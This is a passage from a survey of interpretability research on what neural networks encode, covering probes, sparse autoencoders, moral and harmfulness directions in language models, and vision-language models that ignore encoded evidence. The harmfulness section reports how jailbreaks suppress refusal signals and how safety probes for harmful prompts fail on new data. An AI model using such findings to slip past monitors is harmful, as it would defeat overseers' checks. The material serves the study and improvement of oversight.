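A stronger test repeats the process, fitting a probe and deleting its direction until no linear probe beats chance. It then deletes all those directions at once in the running network and compares the damage with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions. Elazar and colleagues combined this kind of erasure with a test of behaviour in 2021. In Jiang's experiments, the full erasure removed 0.71 and 0.89 of the accuracy of two pretrained models, while deleting random directions removed less than 0.03. One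 pretrained model lost only 0.02% of its accuracy on the odd-or-even task after a single deletion, but nearly all of it after the full erasure. The method still misses any copy of the feature that a linear probe can't find.

A researcher can also swap values between two runs, for example by giving the robot with an empty spoon the "food" component from a run with a full one. If the robot then heads for the mouth instead of going back for a refill, that component can influence its behaviour. But Jiang cites earlier work by Makelov and colleagues showing that such a swap can activate a pathway the network doesn't ordinarily use, so the behaviour changes as if the feature had changed.

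### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike a probe, a *sparse autoencoder* does not require anyone to name the feature or label examples. It is a second network that rewrites the model's internal values as a combination of a few active units, called latents, out of many thousands. Researchers hope each latent will correspond to a recognizable concept.

If the latents matched real concepts, a probe that used a few of them should need less data and generalize better than one that used all the internal values. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on their 113 datasets. For each dataset, they used validation data to choose the best of several methods, once with autoencoder probes among the options and once without. Autoencoder probes performed best on 14 datasets, but including them slightly lowered average test performance. These probes gave no overall advantage when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled,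 and they often did worse than ordinary logistic regression on altered data, such as text in another language.

Results from 2026 point the same way:

- *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial data in which the true features are known. Ordinary probes reached an F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder.
- *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders with random, frozen components scored only 0.001 to 0.07 below fully trained ones on probing. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.
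- *Shaped SAEs* (2026) describes a newer design that did better on one benchmark but only marginally better on the 113 datasets.

If no autoencoder latent matches a feature, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't encode it. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes a linear probe on a network for analysing neutrino data. The probe predicted errors in the estimated direction with an AUC of 0.925, although no single latent passed the tests for that quantity. Autoencoders may still suggest features that nobody thought to label, but an ordinary probe is better for testing a named feature.

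### What a model extrapolates by

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test for features by fine-tuning a model on a small new task and looking at how it generalizes, without examining its internal values. In the simplest version, they give every state a random label, 0 or 1, and train the model on 100 labelled examples. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels. A model that generalizes by state should give the same prediction for two inputs in the same state, and often different predictions for inputs in different states.

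Vafa and colleagues applied this test to models trained on moves in the board game Othello, where the state is the position on the board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a trained transformer (the type of network behind most language models) scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different ones. The same network without Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Yet the trained models' preferred moves were legal about 90% of the time. They found that the models tended to group different boards that allow the same next moves, which is a form of aliasing.

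By contrast, linear probes in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) recover the squares of the board from an Othello model with 99% accuracy. These experiments are separate, but together they suggest that a board can be easy to recover from a model even if the model doesn't use it to generalize.

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect). They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas. None resembled Newton's law, and three did not include the distance between the bodies. A simpler model given the true masses, positions and velocities led to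 the correct law every time.

*The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the fine-tuning damaged what the model had learned. It repeats the planetary experiment and measures how well several methods predict force in 50 sets of orbits unlike those in training.

| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 |
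| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Nonlinear probe on the unchanged network | 0.88 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

Internò and colleagues found that the network lost much of its encoding of speed and distance when it was fine-tuned on data in which every star had the same mass. Fine-tuning can also add an encoding. In a supernova simulation that their networks predicted poorly, no linear probe reached a correlation above about 0.2, but full fine-tuning reached 0.71, which suggests that the network learned the quantity being tested during the test itself.

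A correlation of 0.91 does not show that the network had discovered Newton's law, either. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on simplified orbits and varied how many past positions the models could use. With two positions, linear probes recovered force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999). With 100, they recovered the dimensions of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly (0.998) and force less precisely (about 0.9). A probe can therefore recover force fairly well from a network that mainly encodes quantities closely related to it. Liu and colleagues also found that the original model encoded even positions imprecisely (R² of about 0.86), which they attributed to dividing each coordinate into 7,000 unrelated bins.

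The test by Vafa and colleagues is more relevant for an overseer who plans to fine-tune a network on a few labels, because any damage from fine-tuning will affect the result in practice too. A probe on the unchanged network is better for learning what the network encodes before fine-tuning.

### When to say that a feature is missing

One failed linear probe does not show that a model fails to encode a feature. Suppose a network has two internal values, p and q, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and food is present exactly when they are equal. No weighted sum of p and q correlates with food, so a linear probe performs at chance, but the product pq always shows whether food is present. Internò and colleagues saw a milder version of this in the early layers of their orbit model, where a nonlinear probe predicted force better than a linear one. Results also depend on how the labels are defined.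 Vafa and colleagues note that probes of Othello models gave different results when the labels took account of whose turn it was.

A convincing case that a network does not encode a feature begins by showing that its input contains the feature. For example, a person, or a large network trained on the robot's own images, might be able to tell from those images whether the spoon is full. Linear and nonlinear probes should then fail at every layer, on test data where speed and other clues are balanced between full and empty spoons. The test set must also be large enough to rule out accuracy slightly above chance, since 50% accuracy on 500 images is still compatible with a true accuracy of about 54%.

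The same probes should succeed on a network known to encode the feature. If they don't, the probes may be at fault. Bracket sequences can provide this comparison. Jiang trained some networks to report only how many brackets were open, which doesn't require remembering their types. In a follow-up, Jiang trained networks to track which brackets were open, and probed for this at positions where the count gave no information about it, so a probe could not succeed by relying on the count.

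A minimal pair, such as the same image with and without food, can sometimes show without a probe that a network does not encode a feature. If removing the food changes none of the network's internal values, the network does not encode food in that situation. A change in those values does not show that the network encodes food, because changing a few pixels will usually alter some internal value whether or not the network distinguishes food from anything else.

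Unless a network's internal values are identical for inputs that differ in the feature, researchers can only say that probes up to a certain size, trained on a given number of labels, failed to recover the feature. That may be enough for an overseer who can provide only a few labels, but it would not justify trusting that a network lacks dangerous knowledge, because further training might extract what the probes missed.

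## What tests find about moral and harm-related features in language models

People judge conduct by features such as whether it hurts someone or is unfair. Language models often give sensible verdicts on simple cases, but a verdict alone doesn't show whether the model encodes the harm or responds to words that often accompany harm in its training text. Several studies have looked inside models to find out, and the results depend heavily on what the researchers compare moral text with.

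### Directions for moral foundations

Much of this work uses Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for these five foundations in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They assembled about 200 short scenarios for each foundation, and a similar number about breaches of social convention as a control. They then recorded each model's internal values at the last token of every scenario and computed, for example,

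v = (average over the care scenarios) − (average over the contrast scenarios),

scaled to length 1. The contrast scenarios came from the other foundations or from the breaches of convention.

To test whether these directions worked beyond their own scenarios, the researchers applied them to Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. They scored each post by how far the model's internal values for it lay along v. In the seven base models, which were trained only to predict text, the directions separated moral posts from the social-convention baseline for all five foundations. But the separation could be weak. Yu and colleagues report only that every AUC exceeded 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, and they took each AUC from the layer with the greatest separation.

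Yu and colleagues also steered the models by adding αv to their internal values h while they answered a questionnaire about moral foundations. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers moved almost in proportion to α, up or down according to its sign. Steering also shifted the models' answers about political ideology and general values, so a "loyalty" direction affects more than answers about loyalty. Yu and colleagues point out that these shifts match correlations that psychologists find in people.

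Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate probe for each of six foundations (the same five plus liberty) on models from the OLMo family. Each probe distinguished sentences about one foundation from matched neutral sentences, and in the two main models every probe reached 100% accuracy at its best layer. But the test sets were tiny, and a perfect score on 16 examples is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%. The probes also did well at the first layer, where a model has combined little information across words, so vocabulary may explain much of their success.

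The angles between the probes' directions are more informative. The six moral directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, so they were distinct but had something in common. Six probes for non-moral properties such as tense and topic, built in the same way, averaged 0.013. Both sets of probes matched each sentence with its own neutral counterpart. When Reblitz-Richardson instead used one shared set of neutral sentences for six non-moral properties, the similarity rose to 0.53, because all six directions then pointed away from the same sentences. The study did not control for emotion, so what the moral directions share could be emotional charge.

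The pattern recurred in a larger model, in one with a different architecture, and with 30 published vignettes, although directions from the vignettes aligned only weakly with the original ones (cosines of 0.07 to 0.21). Reblitz-Richardson then added random noise to the internal values until accuracy fell below 60%. One architecture seemed less than half as robust as the other, but most of the gap disappeared when the noise was scaled to the size of each model's internal values. No foundation was reliably more robust than the rest.

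### Moral content, evaluation or the word "morally"

A model might complete "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" or "wrong". *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) points out that this prompt is about a moral matter, calls for a judgment and contains the word "morally". A model component that changes the answer could be responding to any of these.

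To separate them, Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens. Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated 242 pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 on which the annotators largely agreed.

| What the two versions differ in | Example | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| A moral standard | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground | 80 |
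| Prudence | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip | 37 |
| Etiquette | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party | 22 |
| Aesthetics | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion | 24 |
| Evidence | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it | 24 |
| How good a thing or situation is | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought | 40 |

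On a scale from 0 to 3, the annotators gave an average moral rating of 2.8 to the moral pairs and 0.2 to the pairs about other norms (prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence).

The researchers showed each phrase to 14 open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, once followed by "is morally" and once by "is" alone. Each prompt began with two example sentences, one calling something good and the other calling something bad, so that the model would answer with a verdict with either ending. The score S was the total probability of 14 approving next words minus that of 14 disapproving ones. A model's preference on a pair was the difference in S between the better and the worse version.

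The researchers then looked for the attention heads that produce these preferences. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each head, the researchers ran the model on the worse version of a pair, replaced the head's output with its output from the better version, and measured how much S changed. They divided this change by the sum of the changes for all heads on that pair to get the head's share of the effect. If replacing one head's output changes S by 0.02 and the changes for all heads add up to 0.4, that head's share is 5%.

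In each model they tested ten heads, chosen earlier using a separate set of moral pairs. If the heads respond to moral content, their share should be larger on moral pairs than on pairs about other norms, with or without the word "morally". If the heads respond to evaluation in general, their share should be about the same on both. If the heads respond to the word "morally" itself, their share should fall sharply when it is absent.

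The results are consistent with the heads handling evaluation in general, not only moral evaluation. With "morally" in the prompt, the heads' share was the same on moral pairs as on pairs about other norms (ratio 1.00, 97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90, and the heads still had four to five times the share of ten random heads. With "morally" in the prompt, replacing the heads' output with its average removed a median of 23% of the preference on moral pairs and 28% on the others. The same intervention on 400 scenarios from ETHICS, an existing benchmark, removed 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, compared with 1% to 3% for random heads.

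These heads matter even when there is no conduct to judge. Without the word "morally", they had the same share on phrases such as winning or losing a raffle as on phrases about prudence or manners. They mattered less consistently when the model had to choose between two options labelled A and B, and in only about half of the models did removing them do more damage than removing any of the random sets.

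Liga and colleagues also examined 14 sparse autoencoders, each with 37 to 222 latents that separated moral prompts from neutral ones. On the new pairs, the activity of these latents depended mostly on the last word of the prompt. When a descriptive phrase ended in "is morally", they were 70% to 99% as active as on a moral phrase with the same ending. Removing "morally" from a moral phrase reduced their activity to between 1% and 33% of its earlier level, and starting the sentence with "Morally speaking" instead barely raised it. The autoencoders captured little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, so this result about the latents doesn't show that the models lack moral features.

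### How weaker controls produce a "moral" component

Liga and colleagues had chosen the ten heads by comparing moral pairs with descriptive ones, such as a pair about the weather in Paris in summer and in winter. These control prompts ended in phrases like "is typically" and had their own answer words. In this comparison, 442 of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B had significantly larger effects on moral pairs, so most of the network would look specific to moral content.

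| Comparison | Size on moral pairs relative to the comparison pairs |
|---|---|
| Average effect of all heads in Llama-3.2-1B, against descriptive pairs with other endings | 2.25 |
| Average effect of all heads in Llama-3.2-1B, against other norms with the same ending | 1.03 |
| Share of the ten chosen heads, against descriptive pairs with other endings | 1.3 to 2.1 in 13 of 14 models |
| Share of the ten chosen heads, against new pairs about other norms with the same ending | 1.00 on average |

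The third row alone would suggest that nearly every model has a small group of heads specialized for morality, but its control prompts differ from the moral ones in ending, answer words and content, and any of these differences could produce the result. Testing the heads on the same pairs used to choose them also exaggerates their preference, because some scored well on those pairs by luck.

A partly controlled study of the autoencoders could also mistake latents that respond to the word "morally" for latents that encode the judgment of conduct. Far more latents separated moral from neutral pairs than separated moral pairs from pairs about other norms, which suggests that most of them encode the judgment of conduct, but the pairs about other norms also ended in "is morally". In one autoencoder, the latents' average activity on neutral prompts rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when the researchers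 changed the last word to "morally". On moral prompts, it fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when they changed the last word to "typically".

Liga and colleagues computed a direction from the acceptable and unacceptable versions of the pairs about non-moral norms. Steering with this direction raised all 14 models' evaluations of moral phrases too. A direction that shifts moral answers may therefore represent approval in general.

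### The models still encode which standard applies

The models can usually distinguish morality from manners, even though they use shared internal components for both. Liga and colleagues gave them a few examples and then had them complete the phrase "is a matter of". For 81% to 92% of the prompts, the models gave the highest probability to the standard the annotators had chosen, compared with 20% expected by chance.

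The information is also present when the prompt doesn't ask for it. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, the researchers used internal activations to estimate which words each model was likely to produce. At the best layer, the estimated probability of moral words separated moral pairs from pairs about other norms with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.99. Removing or swapping the corresponding direction weakened the preference on moral pairs by 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models, and weakened the other preferences less or not at all.

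Because moral phrases might share a topic, such as children or theft, the researchers wrote 23 sets of "twins" that differ only in who is at risk, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own. A classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral twin 90% of the time. In their answers, the models also often judged harm to others more harshly than the same harm to oneself. So the models encode that a matter is moral, but most of what influences their verdicts on these short phrases is also used in other kinds of evaluation.

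### Harmfulness and refusal

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, which makes it hard to tell whether an internal signal represents harm or the coming refusal. To distinguish the two, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

Researchers recorded the model's internal values at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn. At the end of the instruction, the values for the exceptional cases grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful instruction that the model went on to accept resembled other harmful instructions. At the end of the prompt, the values grouped by whether the model refused.

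The researchers computed one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Steering models along either direction made them refuse harmless instructions. To tell the directions apart, the researchers added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the only allowed answers. Steering a harmless instruction along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". This direction therefore does more than promote refusal words, because it produced refusals in the first test and "Certainly" in the second.

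Steering along the refusal direction usually left the answer at "No", which Zhao and colleagues interpret as an unchanged judgment about harm. This part of the evidence is weaker because the refusal direction may directly elicit refusal words such as "No", as they suggest in an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. The model might therefore have answered "No" whatever its judgment about harm.

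The distinction helps explain some jailbreaks, which reduced the refusal signal but left much of the harmfulness signal in place. On jailbreaks that used persuasion against the model Qwen2, a detector based on the harmfulness signal was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

### Whether harm probes work on new data

A probe for harmful requests is useful only if it works on requests from sources it was not trained on. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish harmful prompts from ordinary ones. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets but ranged from 0% to 43% on harmful prompts from two other datasets. An accuracy near zero means the probe classified nearly every harmful prompt as harmless, which is much worse than guessing.

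To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts but keep their form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless prompts. The table shows how often the probes correctly classified each version of one dataset, AdvBench.

| Model | Original harmful prompts | Harmless, same form | Harmless, paraphrased |
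|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes had largely learned the phrasing of harmful prompts in their training data. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about ending a Python process (a running program).

When Wang and colleagues asked the same models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time. A probe can therefore fail even though the model has the information it needs to classify the prompts. But the direct test used only the original prompts, so it doesn't show whether the models would have classified the harmless rewrites correctly.

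Ordinary testing can hide this problem because it draws training and test prompts from the same datasets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests classifiers of malicious prompts on whole datasets held out from training, and finds that ordinary cross-validation overstates by 8 to 16 percentage points how well they generalize. A classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the language model's internal activations 89% of the time, and the directions that identified the dataset partly overlapped with those relevant to safety.

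Better training data improves probes, but they still perform less well on prompts from a different benchmark. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* describes probes trained on XSTest, a set of prompts in which alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe requests. On unseen types of XSTest prompt, the probes reached AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On prompts from another benchmark, the probes reached 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier 0.64.

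At their default threshold, these probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts in the second benchmark that sounded harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the other benchmark. Changing the model affected the probes less than changing the prompts. The same probes worked about as well on later models trained from the original ones, even though the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees.

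Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, found the main directions along which a model's harmful and harmless personas differ, and trained probes only on positions along those directions. Across ten datasets, these probes generalized better than probes trained on all the model's internal values, presumably because they had fewer accidental correlations to learn.

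### A concept of harm does not supply the facts

In nearly all of these tests, the text includes the facts that determine the label. The playground phrase describes a child crying and someone mocking the child, and the seatbelt phrase includes whose belt is unfastened. But an assistant at work often has to judge an action without being told the fact that makes it harmful.

Suppose a hospital assistant receives a request to prepare a standard dose of amoxicillin for a patient with a chest infection. Amoxicillin is a penicillin, so the dose could kill a patient with a severe penicillin allergy. If the allergy record is not in the prompt, the request reads the same for an allergic patient as for anyone else, so even a perfect probe for "harm to a patient" must give both requests the same score.

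In this example, the model encodes the concept of harm to a patient but has no information about the allergy, so one line from the patient's record would help, but more training on medical harm would not. The same limit applies to harmful requests, because a car's owner and a thief may use exactly the same words to ask how to open the locked car without a key.

A model that does not connect amoxicillin with penicillin allergy could approve the dose even when the patient's allergy record is in its prompt. A hospital would therefore need to check both that the model recognizes the danger when the prompt states the allergy and that allergy records reach the prompt in practice.

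## Information that is encoded but does not affect behaviour

A hospital assistant might have a patient's allergy record in its prompt, encode the danger of amoxicillin clearly enough for a probe to detect it, and still approve the drug. Because the model already encodes the danger, a little well-chosen feedback may be enough to make it act on that information.

### Retraining only the last layer

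Some of the clearest evidence comes from Waterbirds, a benchmark in which a network must tell waterbirds from landbirds. Its makers pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, and only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. Networks trained in the usual way rely heavily on the background. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports an average accuracy of 98.1% for such networks, but only 74.9% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

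The networks had nevertheless learned to recognize the birds. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. A network trained without any mismatched images reached 94% on grey backgrounds and 38.4% on ordinary test images.

The last layer of such a network computes a weighted sum of internal values. Suppose one value is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, another is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background, and training has given them weights of 1 and 2. A waterbird on land then scores 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, so the network classifies it as a landbird, even though the first value is correct.

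Kirichenko and colleagues change only these weights:

1. Train the whole network on all the data as usual.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Collect a small set of images in which all four combinations are equally common.
4. Fit a new last layer to this set by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.

The background does not predict the bird in the balanced set, so it loses its influence. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% of a method that trains the whole network using group labels for every image. Average accuracy fell to 94.2%, because the background had been a useful clue on typical images. The new last layer is a linear probe whose prediction becomes the network's answer. Its success shows that the network had already encoded the bird, and using its prediction repairs the behaviour.

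The gain was smaller for a language model that classified comments as toxic or neutral, where worst-group accuracy rose from 55.6% to 70.1%.

The Waterbirds networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, which may have taught them about birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small networks from scratch on images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a second picture below. The second picture determined the label, but the digit was an easier clue. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. A new last layer could still identify the second picture if it showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck. When the digit didn't match the label in 1% of the training images, a new last layer could identify cars and trucks too.

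### When new weights are not enough

Noisy labels can make a network lose a feature that it would otherwise have kept. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, analyse a simple network that sees a true cue and a misleading one. Training gives the true cue a share of the weight equal to

α = η_m² / (η_t² + η_m²),

and gives the rest to the misleading cue. Here η_t² is the variance of the noise between the true cue and the label, and η_m² is the variance of the noise in the misleading cue. The noisier a cue is, the less the network relies on it.

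Suppose the network can hold only one internal value, a blend of the two cues. Retraining the last layer can change how much weight this value gets, but not the blend itself. Suppose also that the true cue has a variance of 10, and that the noise variances are η_t² = 1 for the true cue and η_m² = 4 for the misleading one. The true cue's weight in the blend, α, is then 0.8. When the misleading cue becomes pure noise, unrelated to the label, the blended value still explains 98% of the variation in the true cue. If the two noise levels are swapped, α is 0.2 and the blended value explains only 38%.

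Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. They changed Waterbirds labels so that 10% disagreed with the bird but only 5% with the background. A new last layer fitted after ordinary training had worst-group accuracy 5.5 points lower than one fitted directly to the pretrained network. With correct bird labels, ordinary training instead raised that accuracy by 1.8 points. Freezing a quarter of the features, chosen without using the labels, raised worst-group accuracy under the noisy labels from 87.6% to 92.4%. Human feedback could cause the same problem if overseers often misjudge whether an answer is correct but consistently prefer long ones.

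A network can also mix two cues in a single internal value. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to photographs of skin lesions in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* In the training data, 46% of the benign images and none of the malignant ones showed coloured patches stuck to the skin. To build a balanced set, the researchers pasted patches onto malignant images.

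| Test images | Correct before retraining | Correct after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |

The retrained network found many more cancers but raised more false alarms, and its accuracy still depended on whether there was a patch. Maps of what individual units responded to show that some units with large weights responded to the lesion when it appeared alone but switched to the patch when there was one. This may explain the results, because no choice of weight can keep the first response and remove the second. Le and colleagues caution that such maps may be inaccurate, and the pasted patches may themselves have given the network a clue.

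### Answers that stay the same when the image changes

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, have more places where a feature can go unused. In a common design, an image encoder turns the picture into internal values, a connector converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model combines them with the question. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, found that these models did far worse on tasks such as judging depth than a direct readout of their own image encoders, and sometimes scored close to chance.

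Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, measured whether models use the part of an image that a question is about. Zhang blurred that part and compared the probabilities p and p′ that the model gave to each possible next token t before and after:

sensitivity = Σ p(t) × ln(p(t) / p′(t)).

A case counts as insensitive if its value is below 0.05. This includes some modest changes, since a model that lowers its probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.8, with "no" as the only alternative, scores about 0.04. Across six models and three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of cases were insensitive.

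Zhang then took 83 cases in which one of the models, Qwen3-VL, was insensitive. Linear probes on the six models' image encoders distinguished the blurred images from the originals 72% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' top answer changed in only 2% to 11% of the same cases.

These figures show that the encoders registered the blur, but not that they encoded the answer. A model can register that a spoon is blurry and still be right that there is a spoon. The probes also read the image encoder, so the information could have been lost before it reached the language model. Insensitivity was not a reliable sign of error either. On one benchmark, Qwen3-VL was wrong in 10.5% of the fifth of cases where it was least sensitive and in none of the fifth where it was most sensitive. On another, it was wrong in 15% of the least sensitive fifth and 25% of the most sensitive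 fifth.

Asking a model the colour of a blue banana is a more direct test, because the model has to report the feature that the researchers probe for. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, showed ten models 493 objects in unusual colours. Depending on the model, the colour in the image prevailed over the expected one in 58% to 96% of cases. Linear probes recovered the true colour from early layers with an AUC above 0.86, and did so almost equally well whether or not the model answered correctly.

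The researchers also replaced the models' internal values with those from an ordinary picture, such as one of a yellow banana. This changed between 60% and 84% of answers from the colour in the image to the object's usual colour, so the models use the colour they encode. When they answer "yellow" for a blue banana, the usual colour of bananas has outweighed the encoded blue. Larger versions of two of the models made this mistake less often. In one family, the share of answers that matched the image rose from 75% to 96%.

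### Where the evidence begins to influence the answer

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced visual evidence through the models' layers using 197 pairs of images, such as a picture of an ostrich with two legs and the same picture edited to show three. The small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the normal images but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of the 138 pairs where it counted the normal image correctly, it gave the same number for the edited image.

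Probes could often read the new count from the middle layers. When the model wrongly gave the familiar number, a probe with more than 90% accuracy on held-out images assigned the new count a probability above one half in 49.8% of cases. For a larger model in the same family, the figure was 62.5%. In some of the remaining failures, the model may never have encoded the new count.

Zhou and colleagues then tested, at each layer, whether edits that moved the probe's reading further towards the new count also moved the model's output further. In layers 12 to 23, a change of one standard deviation in the probe's reading was associated with a shift of only 0.12 in the output scores. From layer 24 onwards, the shift was 0.88.

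To test for a causal effect, the researchers took the internal values at the last position of the prompt in the edited image's run and inserted them into the normal image's run. This had little effect in the early and middle layers. The effect more than tripled at layer 27, almost entirely in the attention step. But the later layers still had access to the normal image's values at all the other positions, which may have undone changes made in the early and middle layers. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues replaced values only at the last position, almost no answers flipped, and they had to replace the values at the image positions as well.

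Zhou and colleagues also blurred images from twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until even the outlines of objects disappeared. The three models they tested kept the same answer at every step in 28.7%, 32.2% and 48.1% of cases. On a benchmark of questions about whether an object is present, 93.3% of the unchanged answers were correct, compared with 92.7% of all answers to the original images. Answers that did not depend on the blurred detail therefore scored about as well as the rest. Some of these answers may be justified, because a heavily blurred beach can still look like a beach.

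### Losing and rebuilding information inside the model

Some failures of this kind happen because the model has lost the information, not because it fails to use it. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, compared each image's nearest neighbours before and after the connector, and in two of three models about half of them changed. They also trained a network to reconstruct the encoder's values from the connector's output. The model was more likely to answer wrongly when the reconstruction was poor in the part of the image that mattered, which suggests that the connector had lost information the model needed. A change of neighbours alone is weaker evidence of loss, because the third model, Qwen2.5-VL, kept only about a tenth of its neighbours, yet its connector's output was better than its encoder's for finding pictures of the same bird species.

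The language model can lose visual information too. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, found that information about the outlines of objects built up over the first two thirds of the layers and then fell steeply. At their best, the language model's visual representations carried more information than the connector had delivered on all six tasks tested, but on three they carried less than the image encoder had before it was trained jointly with the language model.

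The same study found that the model encoded a large amount of information it did not use. When asked which of two pictures shared a style with a third, the model was right 53.8% of the time, while a simple comparison of its internal values gave the right answer 81.1% of the time.

Language models can also make up for a weak image encoder. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could identify parts of objects, such as a cat's ear. When they stopped the encoder from combining the part with the rest of the picture, the language model combined them instead and could still largely identify the part. Performance collapsed only when they blocked this step in both the encoder and the language model. A feature missing from the encoder may therefore still appear in the language model.

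### What feedback can change

Feedback can give an encoded feature more weight if the training data separate it from the easier cue. Suppose the feeding robot scores movements by

score = w₁ × slow + w₂ × food,

where each feature is 1 or 0, and that in every recording the robot moves slowly exactly when the spoon is full. Only the sum w₁ + w₂ then affects the predictions, so weights of (2, 0) and (0, 2) fit every comparison equally well. A comparison between a slow empty spoon and a fast full one separates them. The first set of weights favours the empty spoon by 2 points and the second favours the full spoon by 2. An overseer who suspects that speed is standing in for food can ask for such comparisons, but one who has never thought of speed may not know which ones to collect.

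Zhou and colleagues tried this kind of training on the miscounting model. They used reinforcement learning on normal and edited images with the same question, and most of the reward depended on the final answer. Accuracy on the cases they analysed rose from 11.6% to 65.2%. The training changed only the language model, which suggests that the image encoder was already supplying usable information. Some of the gain may be memorization, because the training images came from the same dataset as the test images.

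*Hidden in plain sight* also supports training the language model. Fine-tuning it improved performance more than fine-tuning the image encoder or the connector, and adjusting the prompt helped only a little. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, raised accuracy without training by highlighting the image regions that the model's deeper layers attended to.

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about an image when there is no image. Some of the answers came from the wording of the question, but in other cases the model formed false visual content internally and answered from that. Removing questions that a model can answer from their wording alone would prevent only the first kind of answer.

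### Telling unused from unencoded

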